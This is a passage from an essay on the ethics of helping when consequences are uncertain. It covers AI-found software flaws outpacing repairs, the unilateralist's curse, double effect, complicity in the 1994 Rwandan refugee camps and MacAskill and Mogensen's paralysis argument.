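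The gap has since grown. The security firm VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 reported findings in November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. These figures must leave out some repairs, because Techzine reports that Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Some findings were also duplicates or mistakes. But if AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption of a quick patch no longer holds, and announcing a flaw gives attackers more time to use it.

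Attackers don't seem to have gained much so far. VulnCheck found that only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic had been exploited. Anthropic's restrictions may have helped, since it had published only about a fifth of its findings. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already recommended giving powerful tools to chosen defenders first. It favours security companies that can each protect hundreds of customers, and defenders who lack resources. In the formula for help shared between a protector and a harmful actor, choosing these defenders means each unit of help prevents more harm, while restricting access keeps the harmful actor's share small. Glasswing suggests that defenders also need people to make the repairs.

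Researchers still disagree about the balance between attack and defence. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that AI will help attackers more, because they need only one successful attack and can tolerate unreliable tools, whereas a defender who relies on a faulty tool may leave a hospital or power station exposed. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards work on attacks too much, but accepts that researchers in some areas still need to understand the threats before they can defend against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-meant research on AI defences may make the risks worse, and describes how to influence the balance as an open question.

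### Waiting for evidence

Given the manager's best-guess probabilities for the harm rate, opening the clinic is worth 10 healthy years on average. If she learned the true rate before deciding whether to open it, the average would be 40. But patients go without treatment while she investigates.

Suppose the clinic would run for one year, with its benefit and harm spread evenly, and an investigation would take three months. If she waits, she keeps three quarters of the value of an informed decision, or $0.75 \times 40 = 30$ healthy years. Waiting is better than committing to the full year now as long as the investigation takes less than nine months.

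If she can close the clinic at any time, though, she should open it straight away and investigate while it runs. The first three months are worth $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ healthy years on average, which brings the total to 32.5. Her more pessimistic colleague expects the full year to be worth −20, so he would expect to lose 5 by opening early and should wait. Waiting is also better for the manager if the group takes the whole fee on the first day, because closing the clinic later wouldn't get the money back.

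All of this assumes that the investigation succeeds. If it has only a probability $q$ of revealing the harm rate, and she opens the clinic anyway when it fails, waiting is worth

$$0.75\,(10 + 30q),$$

which is more than 10 only if $q$ is above one in nine. If $q$ is zero, she loses 2.5 healthy years and learns nothing.

Sometimes there are clear reasons to expect $q$ to be close to zero. An armed group may hide its accounts, and no three-month study will show how a clinic affects politics in 200 years. In other cases, the evidence exists only if somebody acts. The manager may be unable to find out how the group responds to a clinic until one opens, so she could learn something from a small trial that she couldn't learn by waiting.

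Evidence can also arrive too late to use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension recognised since the 1970s. Managing a technology's risks requires both knowledge of them and enough control to act on it, but during innovation, more of one tends to mean less of the other. If a government waits to see what a new AI system does, millions of people may depend on it by then. The article also observes that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. So someone who delays should study how the harm would occur rather than just wait for it to appear.

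### When any one person can act

Even if every helper judges carefully, a harmful project may go ahead because many people were in a position to start it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases where any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. Suppose $N$ people all want to do good, and each independently has a probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one of them acts is

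$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If five research teams are deciding whether to publish a dangerous technique, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one publishes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Even if no team is selfish or biased towards publishing, the group publishes too often because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 and thought they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to do it for the plague of rabbits to follow.

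They suggest three remedies. The first is for everyone to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This can be impossible when the dispute is about whether to reveal the information. People may also still disagree even after sharing.

The second is for each person to allow for the curse. If I am the only one who wants to go ahead, my estimate is probably too high, so I should act only if the project looks good by a wide margin. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, the estimate should be above 0.54 times the typical error, and with four it should be above the typical error itself. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

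The third is to act on the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. A group can vote, follow an existing law or let one member decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference the following year, where they agreed on guidelines.

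Requiring everyone's consent creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone and blocks too many good projects. The results below assume that each of five people also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial act.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 67% | 0.03% |
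| One chosen person | 20% | 20% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote does well here because the five people make independent mistakes. If they have all read the same misleading report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and voting will help much less. The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project harmful may never have learned how to carry it out, so a vote among those who can carry it out will favour going ahead.

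Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, so the case seems to count against deferring to colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone acts that turned out well more readily than failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that more deference could make matters worse in a society that already discourages dissent. So a researcher who disagrees with her colleagues about publishing should ask whether they are reluctant because of the evidence or because everyone in the field is afraid to speak.

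### Side effects of the remedies

Each of these remedies has indirect effects of its own. *Thinking Out Loud*, a discussion of safety technologies, gives the examples of large cars, which shift risk onto people in smaller ones, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land. Even low-emission technologies, which Sandbrink and colleagues use as their model, have such effects. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes 12 trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovations. This is good evidence that remedies usually create some new risks, but not that the new risks are as large as the old ones. Solar power, for example, can have 12 drawbacks and still be much safer than coal.

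In the clinic example, the force of this objection depends on how large the elders' side effects could be. Hiring the elders reduced the distance between the best and worst results from 380 healthy years to 76. Suppose it also has side effects worth between −20 and +20, perhaps because the group gains standing by negotiating with the elders. The net value would then be between −15 and +101. The manager could no longer be sure that the clinic does good, but her worst result would still be far better than −300, and she may be able to investigate or offset a harm of 20. If the side effects could be worth anything from −150 to +150, the range would be 376 healthy years wide, and she would have paid for the elders without making the sign any clearer.

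For effects over a few years in one district, she has a fair chance of finding out which case she is in by asking people who know the elders and the group. She can't do this for effects over several centuries. Like the clinic, the elders may change who holds power in the town and who moves there, and nobody has a reason to think that these effects would be smaller than the clinic's or would cancel them. A cheaper fee settlement makes the clinic better targeted, but someone who wants to make the whole future better still can't judge its total effect.

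## Responsibility for what others do with the help

An agency that can't tell whether its work does more good than harm may still have moral reasons to continue or stop. Many people think that besides the size of a harm, it matters whether a helper intends it, contributes to it or merely fails to prevent it. DiGiovanni, who thinks we are clueless about total consequences, accepts that other moral norms can guide us. But these norms can help the agency only if it can apply them without knowing the total consequences of its work.

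### Double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first bombing but may permit the second.

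A traditional Catholic version has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent doesn't want the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
3. The bad effect isn't what produces the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Suppose an agency sends food along a road where al-Shabaab charges a toll, and expects the group to spend some of the money on attacks. Delivering food is a good act, so the agency seems to meet condition 1. A critic could reply that the act is really paying a terrorist group, which is wrong in itself. The doctrine doesn't settle which description to use.

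The agency clearly meets condition 2. If a thief stole the toll money from the gunmen that night, the food would still arrive and the agency would be glad.

Condition 3 is harder to apply. The lorry gets through because the gunmen receive money, so if the bad effect is that al-Shabaab gets richer, the agency is using a bad effect as a means. If the bad effect is the later attack, the agency isn't using it as a means, because the attack doesn't help the lorry get through. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

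The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims to achieve something through their involvement. The agency doesn't involve the villagers whom al-Shabaab later attacks, so it passes Quinn's test. It would fail if it gave the group food in return for driving a rival clan off the road.

Condition 4 brings back the original problem, because the agency can't decide whether the food is important enough without some idea of how much harm the toll will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against thinking that a harm is permissible just because nobody intended it. A doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she only intended to relieve the pain.

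The doctrine does add one useful demand. Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee causing harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. The clinic that could hire elders to recover most of its fee would have a reason to do so even if it meant giving up 15 healthy years. The charity can see that reason without knowing exactly how much harm the fee does, though it needs a rough idea of the harm to know how much to give up.

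### Complicity

Complicity concerns the helper's part in someone else's wrongdoing, which can include encouraging it, making it easier or overlooking it, whereas double effect concerns the helper's own plan. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that complicity comes in degrees and can sometimes be right on balance. So an agency's complicity doesn't by itself show that it should leave.

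On a graded view like theirs, a helper's responsibility depends partly on what it knows. An agency that has no reason to suspect theft is less to blame than one that watches armed men load its food onto their lorries. But an agency can't reduce its responsibility by refusing to check whether its food is being stolen.

The size of the contribution matters too. Paying for a militia's ammunition is worse than selling its cook a few vegetables, even if both end up supporting the same attack. But contributing isn't quite the same as making a difference. If ten donors each give an armed group a tenth of what it needs, and an eleventh would have replaced any of them, each donor has clearly contributed even though none of them individually made a difference.

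Finally, complicity depends partly on whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. If two men pay an armed group the same sum, the one who admires its cause is more complicit than the one who pays at gunpoint. Aid agencies rarely share an armed group's purpose, so their complicity depends mostly on what they know and how much they contribute.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

In 1994, relief agencies had to decide whether to keep working in camps run by people who had just organised a genocide. From April to July, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed between 800,000 and a million members of the Tutsi minority, and many Hutu who opposed the massacres. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army won the war, the defeated leaders fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), Tanzania and Burundi, and took hundreds of thousands of people with them. Some refugees left under threat, some obeyed propaganda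 and others feared the rebels' revenge.

The Rwandan refugees urgently needed help. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) collects internal documents and interviews from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. Cholera had spread through the region's camps, and a survey in the collection found that 8.3% of the people it covered in the Katale camp in Zaire had died within 20 days.

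The leaders soon controlled much of the relief. At Benaco in Tanzania, they drew up the food distribution lists. A census in July cut the number of people receiving food from 350,000 to 230,000, which suggests that about a third of the rations had been going to people who didn't exist. At the Mugunga camp in Zaire, a UN official estimated that the defeated army was taking 40 to 60 per cent of the aid. Soldiers and militias prepared to invade Rwanda and attacked refugees who tried to go home.

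Not everyone understood this at first. Nicolas de Torrenté, who worked for MSF France at Benaco, recalls shaking hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer. He and his colleagues could see that the refugees were well organised, but didn't connect this with the genocide until MSF France's director visited in June and explained the link. According to The Security Distillery's *Doctors with dilemmas*, some agencies working around Goma, in Zaire, didn't believe that anyone was diverting aid.

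The agencies tried making their help conditional. In June, several thousand refugees with clubs and machetes took UN staff hostage to keep a suspected genocide organiser in Benaco. The agencies stopped work in protest, and MSF's international staff stayed out for about a week. The strike helped bring about the census, the suspect's departure and a promise of more police, but the leaders kept control. De Torrenté later wrote that the strategy had in a sense trapped MSF France, because its only real means of pressure was threatening to leave.

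In November, agencies in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers, but they didn't get one. MSF France then left the camps in Zaire, and in December it left those in Tanzania. It explained its decision publicly. The medical emergency was over, and the organisation refused to legitimise the people responsible for the genocide or strengthen their power over the refugees. It argued that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself, so it wasn't obliged to stay wherever people needed help.

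Fiona Terry coordinated MSF France's work in Tanzania in the months before it left. In her later book *Condemned to Repeat?* (2002), she describes the paradox of humanitarian action, which is that aid can prolong the suffering it is meant to relieve. Arjo Berkhout, who had already resigned from MSF Holland over the camps, gave another reason to leave. He thought an organisation could speak out more forcefully once killers could no longer use it.

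MSF's Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and the sections thought there was more to try. The Belgian section tried to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, while the Dutch section collected evidence to persuade governments to act. Many aid workers also pointed out that most refugees weren't killers. Agencies had vaccinated more than 70,000 children at Benaco, and a manager from the charity CARE told *Le Monde*, "You can't tell me that they are guilty."

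In July 1995, the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave too, because the situation hadn't improved. This suggests that MSF France was right to doubt that the agencies could break the leaders' control. It doesn't show that leaving earlier was better for the refugees, who received another year of care from the sections that stayed. We also can't tell how much MSF France's departure weakened the leaders, since other agencies kept working and much of the stolen food came from the World Food Programme.

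The idea of complicity is more useful for explaining why the sections disagreed than for settling the disagreement. By late 1994, all the sections knew who ran the camps, and none shared the leaders' purpose. They disagreed about whether they could reduce their contribution to that purpose, and about how to weigh that contribution against the needs of the sick.

### The paralysis argument

Both sides could agree that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Most people who reject consequentialism believe something like this. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this belief makes cluelessness a worse problem for non-consequentialists, even though it might seem to protect them because they needn't try to produce the best total consequences.

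Most people think you shouldn't drive over one person on a narrow path to rescue five who are drowning. Two common views together explain why. One is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. The other is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide an equally large benefit.

MacAskill and Mogensen then imagine a box of magic dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar, and the dice either save a stranger or kill one, with no reason to expect one result more than the other. Anyone who holds the two common views should leave the box alone, because saving one person doesn't make up for killing another.

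Driving to the supermarket is similar. Like helping an old lady across the road, it affects who is born, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others prevent them. Suppose an act saves $b$ lives directly, and its remote effects cause $n$ deaths and prevent $n$ others. If each death the agent causes counts $w$ times as much as a life saved, the act scores

$$b + n - wn = b - (w-1)n.$$

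With $b = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the score is +1 if $w = 1$, but −999 if $w = 2$. Sitting still also leads to some deaths and prevents others, but the agent apparently only allows the deaths it leads to, so they get no extra weight and the deaths prevented cancel them out. She should therefore do as little as possible, even if acting would save a life.

Giving harms extra weight undermines the usual reason for not worrying about simple cluelessness. The remote harms and benefits of helping an old lady across the road cancel in expectation only if they count equally. If harms count for more, the expected remote effects weigh against helping her, even though nobody has learned anything new about the future.

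MacAskill and Mogensen argue against restoring the balance by also giving extra weight to benefits the agent actively brings about. In their example, you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person have it, so doing good yourself has no comparable priority.

They are less certain that sitting still counts as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have surely killed her. But they think such cases are unusual, and that if sitting still didn't count as merely allowing, the argument would require some other form of passivity that is hardly more attractive.

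### Another person's free choice

An obvious reply is that most remote harms are somebody else's doing. If a person born because of your shopping trip grows up to murder someone, the murderer is to blame. An aid agency could say the same about al-Shabaab, whose commanders freely choose to spend the toll on violence.

MacAskill and Mogensen object that this would excuse too much. In their example, a brutal dictator offers to buy weapons from you, and will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. They hold that you should still refuse, even though the killings depend on the dictator's choices and would happen anyway.

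A more moderate reply is that another person's choice reduces the helper's responsibility without removing it. That is plausible for the agency, which has much less control over al-Shabaab than over its own drivers. But if the extra weight on harm falls from $w = 2$ to $w = 1.1$, the act that saves one life still scores −99. The reply prevents paralysis only if the extra weight on remote harms disappears almost completely. Even then, it wouldn't cover accidents caused by bad luck, where nobody chose to hurt anyone.

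Some evidence also suggests that our intuitions about indirect harm are unreliable. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) described a drug company to 150 people. In one version, the company raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In another, it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the direct price rise more unethical (6.85 out of 10, compared with 5.05 for the sale). People who compared the two versions thought selling the drug was worse.

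The side-by-side result partly reflects the higher final price. But in a later experiment, Paharia and colleagues found that when people made such comparisons, acting through someone else mattered only if it suggested that the company had less control or foresight. This fits the agency's case quite well, since its lack of control over al-Shabaab is a real excuse and its use of a middleman isn't.

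### Intention and prior risk

The doctrine of double effect suggests another possible solution. In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's proposal to give extra weight only to harms that we intend or use as a means. Someone driving to the supermarket doesn't intend the accidents that the trip may cause over the next century, or use them as a means, so the drive is permissible. But the proposal may also permit driving over one person to rescue five who are drowning, since the driver doesn't need that person to die. Most people who believe in constraints on doing harm would find this hard to accept.

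Chappell suspects that such constraints mostly reflect how vividly we picture the victim. If so, we have no principled reason to give the person on the path more weight than strangers in the distant future.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores a different limit. On her view, if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, given what we know beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Driving over the person on the path raises that person's risk. A shopping trip will eventually lead to somebody's death, but it is as likely to prevent an accident for any particular person as to cause one.

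MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related reply using a hypothetical ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more of its passengers. The ambulance lowers everyone's risk in advance, but they think a community shouldn't buy it. The example isn't decisive, since most people accept vaccines that make everyone safer but very rarely kill someone.

Unruh's limit seems the most promising of these replies for ordinary life, but it gives little help to an agency that pays an armed group a toll. If the toll raises the risk to villagers the group attacks, the agency still has a stronger reason not to do that harm. But if the food might also keep young men from joining the group, the agency may not know whether the villagers' risk goes up or down. It is then clueless again, because it can't tell whether the stronger reason applies.

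MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is for people to escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the distant future, because the expected good could then be large enough to outweigh the harm, even when harm is given extra weight. But this is extremely demanding, and it assumes that we can tell which projects improve the distant future, which Friederich and DiGiovanni both doubt.

### When the net benefit is unknown

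Giving harm extra weight can settle a case that the expected consequences leave open. The clinic that pays fees to an armed group breaks even at a harm rate of 10 healthy years lost per $1,000, and the plausible rates run from 2 to 40. If harm counts $w$ times as much as benefit, the break-even rate becomes $10/w$. At $w = 2$ it is 5, and the case is still unclear. If $w$ is above 5, the break-even rate is below 2, the lowest plausible rate, so the charity should close the clinic.

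It is hard to justify a particular weight. Most people who think harming is worse than failing to help have no figure in mind, and the verdict here could depend on whether the weight is 4 or 6.

They would also have to decide which harm to count. If the group would have raised 95% of the fee anyway and the charity counts only the other 5%, the clinic does good on balance. But if the charity is responsible for everything the group does with the fee, as the arms dealer seems to be for what the dictator does with the weapons, it should count the whole $20,000. The break-even rate then falls from 100 to 5, even if harm gets no extra weight, and the case is unclear again. The charity could then close a clinic that helps its patients and makes almost no difference to the group's victims.

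Other decisions don't depend on these figures. A man who had encouraged the genocide on the radio began giving political speeches in MSF Spain's clinic at Benaco, and the staff decided that he could come in only if he was ill. They didn't need to estimate the propaganda's effect on the war to have good reason to keep it out, and doing so deprived no patient of care.

Leaving the camps altogether was a harder decision because it would have meant abandoning patients as well as refusing to support killers. If an organisation can't decide by the consequences, it can reasonably leave because it won't lend legitimacy to killers, or stay because it won't abandon patients. Neither reason is evidence about which decision will leave more of the refugees alive.
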